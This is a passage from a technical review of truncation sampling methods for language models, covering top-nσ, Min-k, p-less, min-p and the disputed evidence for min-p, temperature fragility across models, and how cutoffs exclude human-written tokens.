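Here σ is the standard deviation of all the logits, and n is usually 1. In their reference case, σ is about 2.2, which makes n = 1 roughly equivalent to min-p at 0.11. In the eight-token example, σ is about 1.2, and the rule keeps two tokens.

Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Min-k Sampling*, object that σ depends mostly on thousands of irrelevant tokens at the bottom of the list. Their rule looks for the sharpest drop near the top. It sorts the logits from largest to smallest, z_1 to z_V, and computes for each position

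w_i = (z_i − z_{i+1}) / (z_1 − z_V) × 1/i

The cutoff comes after the position with the largest w. Because of the factor 1/i, a drop after the fifth token counts only a fifth as much as an equal drop after the first. In the eight-token example, the logits fall by 0.88 between the first and second tokens, and every later drop is much smaller after weighting, so Min-k keeps one token, like greedy decoding.

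Ding and colleagues include a safeguard against keeping too few tokens when no drop stands out. It keeps at least τ / (z_1 − z_V) tokens, rounded down, where τ is 3 by default. This minimum exceeds one only if the most probable token in the vocabulary is at most 4.5 times as probable as the least probable one, which is close to a uniform distribution. The safeguard therefore almost never matters, and removing it didn't affect reasoning scores. It also doesn't prevent a large first drop from removing every token but the first, even when the second is a good choice.

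The p-less rule has no setting to tune. Tan, Wu and Howard (2025), in *p-less Sampling*, set the floor at the sum of the squared probabilities:

A = {i : p(i) ≥ Σ_j p(j)²}

Tan and colleagues keep only tokens whose probability is at least the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens. This sum is the chance that two independent draws from the distribution give the same token. If the model's probabilities are correct, it is also the chance that a random draw matches the right token. The sum can't exceed the largest probability, so at least one token always survives.

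In the eight-token example, the sum of squared probabilities is 0.296 and only the first token survives. P-less becomes greedy decoding whenever the leading token has a probability above about 0.62, because the other tokens then share less than 0.38 and the leading token's square alone exceeds 0.38. In the earlier football boots example, where the right price had a probability of 0.68, this would have excluded the wrong price. It would also exclude the right token when that token came second to one this probable.

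Tan and colleagues also offer a looser version for tasks that call for variety. It subtracts (1 − S) / (V − 1) from the floor, where S is the sum of the squared token probabilities and V is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that lowers the floor by at most 0.00002, so the two versions should behave almost identically except where probability is spread over thousands of tokens. Calling the method parameter-free is a little generous, because squaring is itself a choice, and Tan and colleagues note that other exponents would give a family of similar rules.

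### Whether temperature comes first

Temperature can be applied before or after truncation, and the order can change which tokens survive. At T = 2, the eight probabilities become 0.29, 0.18, 0.14, 0.12, 0.10, 0.07, 0.06 and 0.04. The table shows how many tokens each rule keeps before and after this change. The example uses an epsilon floor of 0.05, much higher than any realistic setting, because eight tokens don't have a real tail.

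| Rule | Tokens kept at T = 1 | Tokens kept if T = 2 comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 5 | 6 |
| Locally typical, p = 0.9 | 5 | 6 |
| Min-p, m = 0.05 | 6 | 8 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.05 | 5 | 7 |
| Eta, ε = 0.05 | 5 | 8 |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Min-k, τ = 3 | 1 | 1 |
| p-less | 1 | 2 |

If truncation comes first, the T = 1 column applies at every temperature, and temperature only redistributes probability among the surviving tokens. Tang and colleagues report that probability-based methods such as top-p typically apply temperature first, so raising T both flattens the distribution and keeps more low-probability tokens.

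Min-p shows the effect most clearly. In terms of the original probabilities, a token survives temperature followed by min-p if

p(i) / p_max ≥ m^T

With m = 0.05 and temperature applied first, min-p keeps tokens whose original probability is at least 5 percent of the top token's at T = 1, but only 0.25 percent at T = 2. In the example, the two least probable tokens share 3 percent of the original probability. They are never sampled if min-p comes first, but they make up 10 percent of draws if T = 2 comes first. With T = 0.5 applied first, top-p keeps two of the eight tokens and min-p keeps three, so a low temperature also makes the cutoff stricter.

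Tang and colleagues illustrate this by asking Llama-3-8B to pick a random digit. At T = 1, min-p with m = 0.1 allowed only digits, but 3 was about twice as likely as 9. At T = 1.5, the digits' probabilities were closer to equal, but min-p also allowed "123" and a whitespace token. The task requires selecting the digits first and then flattening their probabilities.

Top-k keeps the same tokens at any temperature, because temperature never changes their order. Top-nσ does too, because temperature divides the gaps between logits and their standard deviation by the same number. Ding and colleagues prove that temperature doesn't move the drop that Min-k locates either. Their proof doesn't cover Min-k's safeguard, whose value would grow with temperature if it were computed from tempered logits. It stays fixed in their algorithm because truncation happens before temperature is applied.

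A rule that keeps the same set of tokens at every temperature can still produce bad text at high temperatures. Ding and colleagues tested several rules on mathematics problems at an extreme temperature, T = 10. Accuracy fell to nearly zero with top-k (k = 20), top-p and min-p, while top-nσ and Min-k still produced workable reasoning. At that temperature, top-k picks almost evenly among 20 tokens, most of which are wrong at most steps. Rules that often keep only one or two tokens leave few probabilities for temperature to flatten, which probably explains much of their stability. Under these rules, repeated samples can differ only at the steps where more than one token survives.

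### Truncation as undoing the smoothing of training

The rules above are heuristics, but there are two theoretical defences of cutting the tail. Hewitt and colleagues treat the model's next-token distribution as a mixture:

P_model = λ × P_true + (1 − λ) × Q

P_true covers only words that could come next. Q is the nearly uniform probability that training leaves on every word, so a word that could never come next gets all its probability from Q.

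They demonstrate the problem with a much simpler model, which counts how often each word follows the previous four. When they add a small uniform distribution to it, the text becomes incoherent as soon as the sampler draws a word from the uniform part, because the model has never seen the new context. This shows that smoothing can ruin generated text, but the researchers added the smoothing themselves, and they assume that a neural network's errors resemble a uniform distribution.

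If Q is almost uniform and makes up at most 20 percent of the mixture, an impossible word in a vocabulary of 50,000 can't get a probability above about 0.000004, so any word above that limit would be legitimate. The epsilon floors that worked best for GPT-2 were between 0.0003 and 0.0009, roughly 75 to 225 times higher than the limit. Either the errors are far more concentrated than an almost uniform Q allows, or truncation helps by removing words that are possible but poor.

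Eta sampling also assumes that the model is more reliable where its entropy is high. Hewitt and colleagues call this probably their most tenuous assumption. They defend it with examples such as a document that starts with "The", where entropy is high because the training data contains so many valid continuations. But entropy can also be high because the context is unfamiliar. In temperature experiments by Du and colleagues, entropy rose sharply after sampling had led the text into strange contexts. In such contexts, eta sampling's lower probability floor lets in more bad tokens.

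The argument also depends on the assumption that letting in a bad word by truncating too little is much worse than losing a good word by truncating too much. Eta sampling approximates the best rule under the mixture model only if this is true. The assumption is reasonable for a single document that someone will read, but less obviously so for a program that draws hundreds of attempts and can discard the failures.

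### What a probability threshold can guarantee

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* does not assume uniform smoothing. If the model gives every token at least a fraction f of its true probability, it can overestimate any token by at most 1 − f, because the excess must come from the other tokens, and each of those can lose at most a share 1 − f of its true probability. A token with a model probability above 1 − f must therefore have a true probability above zero, so a threshold at that level removes every impossible token.

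The proof is sound, but it requires a high threshold unless the model is extremely accurate. If the model sometimes gives a token only 90 percent of its true probability, the threshold must be 0.1, which keeps three tokens in the eight-token example. If it sometimes gives a token only half, the threshold must be 0.5, which keeps none. For a threshold of 0.0009, the guarantee holds only if no token gets less than 99.91 percent of its true probability. These figures assume the worst case, in which all the missing probability goes to one impossible token. Actual errors are probably spread over many tokens, which may be why low thresholds work in practice without a guarantee.

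The guarantee also doesn't cover possible tokens that fall below the threshold, and a token that counts as possible can still be wrong. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* acknowledges that the "true" distribution of language is unclear, and uses the distribution behind internet text as a substitute. Under that definition, a common misconception has a true probability above zero, and a correct step that nobody would write has a true probability of zero.

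One known source of error is the softmax bottleneck. The last layer computes the logits by multiplying a list of internal numbers by a matrix with one row for each token. GPT-2 XL has 1,600 internal numbers and 50,257 tokens, so it can't set each token's logit independently. Tokens with similar rows get similar logits, even if only one fits. After "Taylor", GPT-2 gives "Swift" a probability of 0.43 and the fragment "Sw" 0.0022, probably because the row for "Sw" resembles the one for "Swift". The surname "Hanson" gets only 0.0017, so no threshold can keep "Hanson" and remove "Sw".

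The paper proposes a method called BAT for identifying tokens that must be possible under the true distribution. If training has minimised the model's error, the model's distribution and the true one must give the same average row of the model's output matrix, with each token's row weighted by its probability. BAT looks for a distribution that has this average, gives the token in question zero probability and stays close enough to the model's distribution. If no such distribution exists, the token must be possible. In a toy vocabulary of three tokens with probabilities 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17, BAT rejects the token at 0.33 and keeps the one at 0.17. It also keeps "Hanson" and rejects "Sw".

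This relies on the strong assumption that the model has reached minimum error in each context. The search for alternatives is also slow, and even a simplified version adds about a tenth of a second per token. In pilot tests on GPT-2, no method was consistently best across model sizes. When both were set to be strict, BAT beat eta sampling on the automatic measure, but human judges preferred BAT's text by only 48 to 47 percent.

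## Min-p and high-temperature sampling put to the test

Min-p's developers make the strongest claim for any truncation rule. They say it keeps text coherent and varied at temperatures that ruin the output of top-p and of plain sampling, which uses no truncation. That would help anyone who draws many samples, because more varied samples are usually worse. Andrew Baker came up with min-p as a hobby project and shared it with open-source enthusiasts. He and five co-authors then tested it in *Turning Up the Heat*, the 18th highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

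### Accuracy at high temperature

Min-p's developers illustrate it with a sentence about rainbows that stops just before the word "light". The model gives "light" a probability of 98.3 percent at T = 1, but only 34.4 percent at T = 3. At T = 3, top-p still allows "water", "sunshine" and "moisture", and raises "light" to only 38.2 percent. Min-p allows only "light" and "sunlight", and raises "light" to 80.9 percent. In the middle of a fantasy story, where many words would fit, min-p keeps a wide choice, as top-p does.

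The main tests used Mistral 7B on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with numerical answers. Min-p used m = 0.05 or 0.1, and top-p used p = 0.9.

| Accuracy of Mistral 7B (%) | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.5 | T = 2.0 | T = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, plain sampling | 27.2 | 22.8 | 25.2 | 5.8 | 0.9 |
| GPQA, top-p | 29.0 | 25.0 | 24.8 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
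| GPQA, min-p | 29.2 | 25.9 | 28.1 | 26.3 | 24.6 |
| GSM8K, plain sampling | 29.6 | 17.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K, top-p | 36.1 | 27.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K, min-p | 35.2 | 30.9 | 18.4 | 6.2 | 0.0 |

The GPQA rows show little about reasoning. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 percent, and Mistral 7B is close to that even at low temperatures. A score near zero means the model no longer gives a readable answer, whereas with min-p it could still name an option.

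GSM8K is more informative because guessing doesn't help. Min-p clearly beat top-p at T = 1.5, but greedy decoding solved 39.4 percent, more than any method in the table. Min-p therefore slowed the loss of accuracy as temperature rose. It had the same advantage in a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, where at T = 3 min-p with m = 0.2 solved 61 percent of GSM8K and top-p almost nothing. At T = 0.7, top-p was slightly ahead, with 93.5 percent against 92.4.

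In the appendix, other rules also hold up if they are strict enough. At T = 2, Mistral 7B solved 30.4 percent of GSM8K with top-p at 0.5 and top-k at 10 combined, about five times the min-p figure in the table. With min-p at m = 0.3, it solved 30.8 percent. Much of the difference in the main results may come from how strict each cutoff was at that temperature, and less from the kind of rule.

### Equal tuning for every sampler

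Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the evidence for min-p and concluded that it did not support the claims made for the method. They suspected that a method looks better when researchers try more settings for it, so they ran GSM8K on nine models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3. They tried six cutoff values for each truncation rule and repeated every run with three random seeds. The two sweeps took about 6,000 hours on high-end graphics processors.

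They then drew the same number of settings for each sampler, varying that number from 1 to 100, and compared the best scores. Schaeffer (2025), in a blog post also titled *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reports that the choice of sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18 models and that top-p did better on the other three. Min-p's developers objected that the runs used a prompt format meant only for Llama models. Schaeffer's team had copied that format from the developers' own notebook. A rerun with the standard format gave nearly the same results, except that min-p led on two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models.

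This is good evidence that min-p doesn't raise the best accuracy a model can reach. It is weaker evidence of how min-p performs at high temperatures, because the analysis takes each sampler's best score wherever it occurs. On problems with one right answer, that is usually at a low temperature, where all the samplers behave much alike. The developers defend comparisons at fixed temperatures by arguing that users commonly pick a temperature and keep it. A user might pick T = 2 to get varied attempts, but would have no reason to pick it for a single correct answer.

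One of the developers' own tests comes closer to that second case. They ran Mistral 7B on GSM8K with majority voting, using 20 settings each for min-p and top-p, and plotted accuracy against variety among the correct answers. Min-p offered the better trade-off. The complaint about tuning doesn't apply, since both methods had the same number of settings, but the test covered only one model and one task. Schaeffer's sweep measured only accuracy, so it can't confirm or refute this result.

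### Human ratings

The developers also asked people to judge stories by Llama 3 70B. They recruited 70 participants through a survey platform, and 54 passed the attention checks. These raters scored the quality and diversity of stories generated at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. Every rater saw the same three stories for each combination of settings, so adding raters did not average out the luck in which stories the model wrote.

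The original paper claimed that min-p consistently beat top-p, based on one significance test that pooled the scores. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the paper had left out a third of the collected scores, those for plain sampling, without mentioning it. They also found that the pooled data included a "low diversity" condition with top-p at 0.1, which is nearly greedy decoding because it keeps only the most likely token whenever that token's probability is at least 0.1. At T = 1, raters gave the top-p stories from this condition 2.4 out of 10 for diversity, which pulled down top-p's average.

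One of the developers had described the low-diversity settings as experimental, so Schaeffer and colleagues concentrated on the high-diversity ones. They ran 12 tests, comparing min-p with top-p and with plain sampling on both scores at all three temperatures. Min-p scored significantly higher in five of them at the usual 5 percent threshold. With 12 tests, some may pass by chance, so they applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. After the correction, only min-p's higher quality score than plain sampling at T = 3 remained significant. In their reading of the raters' written comments, more raters preferred plain sampling than preferred min-p.

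Raters also gave plain sampling 6.8 out of 10 for quality at T = 3, which is odd because it should produce gibberish at that temperature. With Llama 3.1 70B, it solved only 0.08 percent of GSM8K problems at T = 3. The developers later explained that the first study's software applied temperature after truncation, which weakened the contrast between samplers. But plain sampling has no truncation step, so this can't explain why its stories were readable. Some other cutoff may have been active.

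The developers ran a second study with software that applied temperature first. They recruited vetted raters, gave them longer to read, replaced three short passages with one complete story and raised the lowest top-p setting from 0.1 to 0.9. They say the new study reinforced their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same data, because min-p led only at settings where every sampler scored worse than at milder ones. They also found that an average reported as 7.80 should have been 5.80, according to the published ratings. A writer who wants the best stories would choose a lower temperature, where min-p has no clear lead.

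### Judge scores and adoption

The third line of evidence came from GPT-4 Turbo, which compared creative writing from a small open model, openchat-3.5, with text the same model wrote with plain sampling at T = 1. Min-p's best setting, m = 0.1 at T = 1.5, won 56.5 percent of comparisons. At T = 1, the original paper reported win rates of 52.01 percent for min-p and 50.07 percent for top-p.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that min-p's developers had tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, and about ten times as many as for plain sampling. Each method also had two available scores at T = 1, and the min-p paper reported the higher one for min-p (the lower was 50.14) but the lower one for top-p (the higher was 50.43). The revised paper gives 50.43 for top-p.

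That choice makes little difference, because the margin of error on each figure is about 3.7 points. A more serious reason for doubt is in the revised appendix, where a run that appears to repeat the best min-p setting with a different random seed had a win rate of only 52.9 percent. Random variation between runs therefore seems to be about as large as most of the differences between the rules. Schaeffer and colleagues add that comparing every method with plain sampling gives only weak evidence of how min-p and top-p would compare directly, because a judge model's preferences may not be consistent across pairs.

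The claim about adoption fared worst. The reviewed paper said that more than 54,000 repositories on GitHub, a site for sharing code, used min-p and had 1.1 million stars (users' bookmarks) between them. Schaeffer and colleagues counted 453,000 stars across the leading language-model projects. Min-p's developers had searched for terms such as "min_p", which produced many false positives, and they withdrew both numbers. They now cite widely used software that offers min-p, with about 667,000 stars in total. Schaeffer and colleagues call this misleading too, because the total includes users who never turn min-p on.

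The revised version of *Turning Up the Heat* also restores the missing scores for plain sampling and thanks Schaeffer and Kazdan for their comments. The conference abstract reported a "clear preference" for min-p among human raters. The revised abstract drops "clear", but the conclusion keeps the stronger wording. Min-p's developers stand by the main claim and cite independent tests that found similar benefits at medium to high temperatures, including one by the developers of top-nσ. Schaeffer and colleagues partly agree, conceding that the data weakly suggest a benefit at higher temperatures, where absolute performance is meaningfully worse.

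### Thirteen models at ordinary temperatures

Most of min-p's advantage appears at temperatures that few deployed systems use. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, puts typical defaults between 0.6 and 1.0 and asks whether truncation improves accuracy in that range. He tested thirteen open models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters at T = 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, with the same prompts, software and grading. Each model answered the same 100 questions three times per setting. Half came from GSM8K and half from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question.

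The table gives the results for plain sampling on MMLU-Pro. A model reaches the token limit when its answer is unfinished after 1,024 tokens.

| Model | Accuracy, T = 0.7 | Accuracy, T = 1.0 | Accuracy, T = 1.3 | Reached limit, T = 0.7 | Reached limit, T = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 38% | 10% | 11% | 86% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | 33% | 3% | 10% | 92% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61% | 59% | 33% | 29% | 43% |
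| Hermes-3-8B | 47% | 36% | 27% | 0% | 38% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 39% | 41% | 22% | 47% | 68% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44% | 43% | 27% | 0% | 29% |
| Mistral-7B | 29% | 35% | 20% | 1% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65% | 66% | 58% | 2% | 9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63% | 55% | 59% | 26% | 32% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 63% | 65% | 60% | 9% | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61% | 60% | 58% | 12% | 18% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 47% | 47% | 13% | 19% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 61% | 65% | 10% | 12% |

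The first six models, which La Rosa calls fragile, lost between 17 and 38 points from T = 0.7 to T = 1.3. The other seven lost at most 10. On GSM8K, whose solutions are about half as long, only Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B lost heavily, dropping 30 and 38 points. A longer solution gives the model more chances to go wrong. If each token had a 0.2 percent chance of turning the text into nonsense, about 65 percent of solutions would stay coherent at GSM8K's median length of 212 tokens, but only 45 percent at the other test's median of 398.

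The software didn't cause the collapse. When La Rosa ran Llama-3.2-3B through a different program with the original weights, the model lost 40 points on GSM8K and 36 on MMLU-Pro, nearly the same as before. Post-training matters, though, since Hermes-3-8B starts from the same base model as Llama-3.1-8B and lost half as much on MMLU-Pro.

In the fragile models, the share of answers that hit the length limit or gave no readable answer rose by 26 to 78 points, while the share of finished but wrong answers stayed flat or fell. A typical failure starts with a sensible plan and ends in a string of unrelated words. That fits the entropy spike, in which each strange token makes the context stranger. La Rosa had another language model, Claude Fable 5.1, label 152 outputs without being told which model or temperature had produced them. It labelled all eight of Llama-3.1-8B's overlong answers from T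 = 1.3 as degenerate, and all eight from T = 0.7 as coherent reasoning that ran out of room.

Answers that finish at T = 1.3 are often about as accurate as those from greedy decoding. Llama-3.1-8B finished only 19 of 150 attempts, but 79 percent of those were correct, the same as for greedy decoding on the same questions. Qwen3.5-9B and OLMo-3-7B also came within two percentage points of greedy decoding. The finished answers of the other three fragile models were 4 to 16 points less accurate, so degenerate text doesn't explain the whole drop.

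### What truncation recovers

La Rosa also tested truncation on ten of the models, using one standard setting for each rule: top-p 0.95, top-k 40, min-p 0.05 and top-nσ with n = 1. On the six robust models in this group, no rule reliably beat plain sampling at T = 0.7 or 1.0. Across 96 comparisons, the largest gain was 3.3 points.

With so few questions, a small gain could escape notice. La Rosa calculated an upper bound of 9 points on the gain. The data therefore make a large benefit unlikely but can't rule out one of 4 or 5 points, which would matter to many users. The bound rises to 16 points if only the versions of each model closest to full precision are included.

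Every rule improved accuracy on the fragile models at T = 1.3. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over four levels of numerical precision.

| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, T = 0.7 | 78.2% | 47.8% |
| Plain sampling, T = 1.3 | 44.2% | 7.0% |
| Top-p, T = 1.3 | 63.8% | 16.0% |
| Top-k, T = 1.3 | 58.7% | 26.8% |
| Min-p, T = 1.3 | 72.0% | 39.5% |
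| Top-nσ, T = 1.3 | 80.8% | 48.8% |
| Top-p before temperature, T = 1.3 | 73.0% | 37.5% |
| Min-p before temperature, T = 1.3 | 76.2% | 43.5% |

Top-p recovers far more accuracy when truncation is applied before temperature, because temperature then can't loosen the cutoff. In all four fragile models that ran with truncation, the best rule brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at T = 0.7. La Rosa chose that rule after seeing the results, so a rule chosen in advance would recover less. Three of the four models were also included because they had already collapsed.

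The robust models also collapse, but at higher temperatures. La Rosa tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B at temperatures up to T = 2 and counted a model as collapsed once its accuracy fell below half its level at T = 0.7. Under plain sampling, all three collapsed on both tests. Top-p raised the temperature at which they collapsed in half the cases, min-p raised it further, and top-nσ prevented collapse throughout the range.

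These results explain the dispute over min-p. In the developers' GSM8K test, Mistral 7B scored 39.4 percent under greedy decoding but only 17.5 percent under plain sampling at T = 1, so a cutoff could recover a lot of accuracy. Schaeffer's analysis picked the best temperature for each sampler, so it mostly avoided the temperatures where cutoffs help.

La Rosa's study has limits beyond its size. The 50 MMLU-Pro questions were all about business, because the test is sorted by subject, but a second set from all 14 subjects gave similar results on three models. The models were small and ran with extended reasoning off. In a brief check with reasoning on, Qwen3-8B lost 10 points on MMLU-Pro, compared with 3 with it off, so models that reason at length may be more sensitive to temperature.

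### Running hotter behind a cutoff

In a search, collapsed outputs are wasted samples. At T = 1.3, 86 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's attempts at MMLU-Pro ran to the length limit, so a best-of-100 search would have only about 14 finished answers to choose from. A cutoff that removes unlikely tokens can widen the search by keeping more attempts readable, which gives the scorer a larger pool of answers and lets an operator raise the temperature further before the text falls apart.

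Min-p at high temperature makes the search try the model's second and third choices more often but cuts off the tail, so whether it widens the search depends on which tokens the search needs. The developers' best setting with the model as judge was m = 0.1 at T = 1.5. With temperature applied first, this setting keeps only tokens whose original probability is at least 3.2 percent of the leading token's. A token that starts at 10 percent of the leading token's probability rises to about 22 percent of it. A token that starts at 1 percent is removed, though plain sampling at T = 1 would eventually draw it.

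A strict cutoff can cancel the effect of a high temperature. Mistral 7B solved 40.4 percent of GSM8K at T = 3 with min-p at 0.7, slightly more than under greedy decoding. But that setting keeps only tokens with at least 34 percent of the top token's original probability, which leaves one choice at most steps. The same is often true of top-nσ, so high accuracy at T = 2 doesn't by itself show that samples differ. La Rosa did not measure how varied the samples were, or test whether drawing several at a higher temperature and keeping the best one solves more problems.

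La Rosa offers operators a way to find the temperature at which a model starts to fail, and it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The shares of answers that ran to the token limit or omitted the requested final sentence separated fragile models from robust ones. An operator can raise the temperature until those shares jump, then add a cutoff and see how much higher the temperature can go.

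## What a token-by-token cutoff does to whole texts

A cutoff that keeps high-temperature samples readable also removes tokens that a search could have used. Because the cutoff applies to one token at a time, its effect on a whole text isn't obvious from the setting. One way to measure that effect is to count how many tokens in human-written texts the cutoff would have excluded.

Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, did this with five open models of 1.5 to 11 billion parameters and 5,261 fiction texts, Wikipedia articles and news reports, each cut to at most 256 tokens.

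### The exclusion rate

At each position in a text, the model predicted the next token from everything the writer had written so far. The researchers applied a truncation rule to those probabilities and checked whether the writer's actual next token survived. They then moved on with the writer's token in the context, whether or not it had survived. The exclusion rate is the share of tokens that fail this check:

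exclusion rate = (number of positions t where x_t is not in A_t) / L

Here x_t is the writer's token at position t, A_t is the set of tokens the rule keeps there, and L is the number of tokens in the text. The measure doesn't require anyone to judge quality, because a person chose each token in its context.

| Human tokens excluded (%) | Fiction | News | Wikipedia | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
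| Top-k, k = 1 (greedy) | 49.5 | 47.8 | 51.3 | 49.5 |
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18.1 | 15.7 | 20.4 | 18.1 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 8.1 |
| Top-p, p = 0.6 | 28.1 | 28.5 | 29.6 | 28.7 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 7.4 | 8.7 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Top-p, p = 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Writers used the model's most likely token about half the time and one of its five most likely tokens about three quarters of the time, but 4 to 7 percent of their tokens ranked below 100th.

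A high exclusion rate doesn't mean the model is bad. If a writer's tokens were random draws from the model's own distribution, a rule that removes 8 percent of the probability would exclude 8 percent of them on average. In a second analysis of the same models, top-p at 0.9 kept 92 percent of the probability on average (it adds tokens until the total reaches at least 0.9) and excluded 8.8 percent of human tokens, close to the expected 8 percent. The other rules matched about as well. A better model would therefore change which tokens top-p excludes more than how many. Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that a match between averages doesn't prove that the model's individual probabilities are right.

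The true rates may be higher, because the fiction and the Wikipedia articles were probably in the models' training data. As a check, the researchers tested a news report from January 2026, after all the models had finished training. At k = 10, GPT2-XL excluded 24.6 percent of the report's tokens and Qwen2-7B excluded 14.8 percent. These rates are close to the news average, but they come from only one passage.

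### Which words go missing

Garcés Arias and colleagues labelled the parts of speech in 600 of the texts and ran three smaller GPT-2 models on them to see what kinds of words a cutoff removes. At k = 10, the cutoff excluded 42.4 percent of the tokens in content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs, names and numbers) and 12.0 percent of those in function words such as "the" and "of". Adverbs, verbs and adjectives each lost more than half their tokens, while nouns and names lost about 35 percent.

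Loosening the cutoff to k = 50 widened the relative gap. It still excluded 24.4 percent of content tokens, which carry the subject matter, but only 2.7 percent of function tokens, which carry the grammar. These models are older and weaker than most of the five in the main test, so the gap is more informative than the exact percentages. The analysis also doesn't control for how rare each word is.

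The exclusion rate is based only on the word the writer chose, although many others might have fitted. *Balancing Diversity and Risk in LLM Sampling* (Zhou, Keuper and Fritz, 2024) collects these alternatives from about 6.5 million English Wikipedia articles, using a tree in which each sentence opening branches into every word that follows it somewhere in the collection. For 593 openings, the paper compares the number of tokens a rule kept with how far down the model's ranking the rule would have to go to include all of these words.

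A rule that keeps too few tokens after one opening often keeps too many after another. Zhou and colleagues therefore tuned five rules to overshoot by the same average amount and compared how many tokens each one kept. Across seven models, the rules kept 15 to 27 percent of the required number of tokens at the strictest setting. At the loosest, where top-p ended up between about 0.86 and 0.94, they kept 33 to 51 percent. The test is harsh because a single attested word with a very low rank can make the required set enormous.

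Strict cutoffs also made factual answers less accurate on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly. GPT2-XL got 42 percent right with plain sampling, 36 percent with the strictest top-p setting and 34 percent with greedy decoding.

### What probability floors recover

Epsilon and eta sampling, which set a minimum probability for each token, exclude fewer tokens from human text than top-p does when each method keeps the same number of tokens.

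| Rule | Human tokens excluded | Average number of tokens kept | Probability kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 8.8% | 86 | 92% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 4.7% | 211 | 96% |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.0003 | 4.2% | 91 | 96% |
| Eta, ε = 0.0009 | 5.3% | 89 | 95% |
| Locally typical, 0.9 | 8.8% | 91 | 92% |

Garcés Arias and colleagues explain this by saying that a floor widens the set of allowed tokens where many are plausible. That distinguishes a floor from top-k, but top-p widens its set too. A floor differs from top-p in how it distributes the kept tokens across steps. Suppose a rule keeps a token with probability 0.0001 at one step and drops a token with probability 0.01 at another. Swapping the two keeps the same number of tokens and raises the total probability kept. Repeating such swaps leads to a single floor for all steps, which is epsilon sampling. Top-p's cutoff moves with the model's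 confidence at each step, so many such swaps remain possible.

Even the floors leave 4 to 5 percent of human tokens out of reach.

### How detectable the text is

Truncation removes words that people use, so truncated text might be easy to tell from human text. Garcés Arias and colleagues generated about 1.86 million texts with six open models and trained simple classifiers on two measures, how predictable a text is to another model and how rarely it repeats phrases. On average, the classifiers rated a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one about 97% of the time (an AUC of about 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing).

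Looser cutoffs generally made detection harder. Raising p from 0.6 to 0.95 lowered the AUC from 0.978 to 0.935. With top-k, the AUC fell from 0.988 at k = 1 to 0.924 at k = 15 but rose again to 0.955 at k = 50, so excluding unlikely tokens can't be the whole explanation. The software also applied some truncation by default on top of the chosen rule, which makes the settings harder to compare.

A cleaner experiment applied each rule alone to two models. For Qwen2-7B, the less a rule excluded, the harder its text was to detect, and the loosest floor lowered the AUC by 0.14 compared with top-p at 0.9. For GPT2-XL, the same floor reduced exclusion from 9.2 to 6.1 percent, but the AUC rose by 0.01 with one classifier and fell by 0.11 with another. Nobody rated the quality of the text generated with the floors. In an earlier set of 300 human ratings, quality barely correlated with detectability.

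### From single tokens to passages

One excluded token makes a whole passage impossible. If every token had the same chance e of exclusion, independently of the others, the share of human passages of L tokens that stay reachable would be

reachable share = (1 − e)^L

For top-p at 0.95, e is 0.039, and 0.961^100 is about 0.019. Only about 2 percent of 100-token human passages would be reachable.

| Rule | Exclusion rate | 20 tokens | 100 tokens | 256 tokens |
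|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 8.0% | 19% | 0.02% | under one in a billion |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 3.9% | 45% | 1.9% | 0.004% |
| Top-p, p = 0.99 | 0.8% | 85% | 45% | 13% |

Garcés Arias and colleagues warn that the exclusion rate per token doesn't determine how many passages are reachable, because exclusions can depend on each other. At an exclusion rate of 3.9 percent, anywhere from none to 96.1 percent of 100-token passages could be reachable. None would be if every passage had about four excluded tokens, and 96.1 percent would be if all the excluded tokens fell in the other 3.9 percent.

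The share of human passages that truncated sampling can reach is higher if exclusion rates vary between passages. Suppose a quarter of passages are formulaic and have an exclusion rate of 1 percent, while the rest have a rate of 4.9 percent, which keeps the average at 3.9. Then nearly 10 percent of 100-token passages are reachable, about five times the 2 percent expected if every token had the same independent chance of exclusion. The 2 percent figure is therefore probably too low, but even at 10 percent, most human passages would be out of reach.

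These figures are for exact wordings, but a search can use any wording of the right answer. The cutoff matters to a search when it blocks all the correct wordings, for example because they all begin with a step the model ranks low.

### Strange texts that pass and ordinary ones that fail

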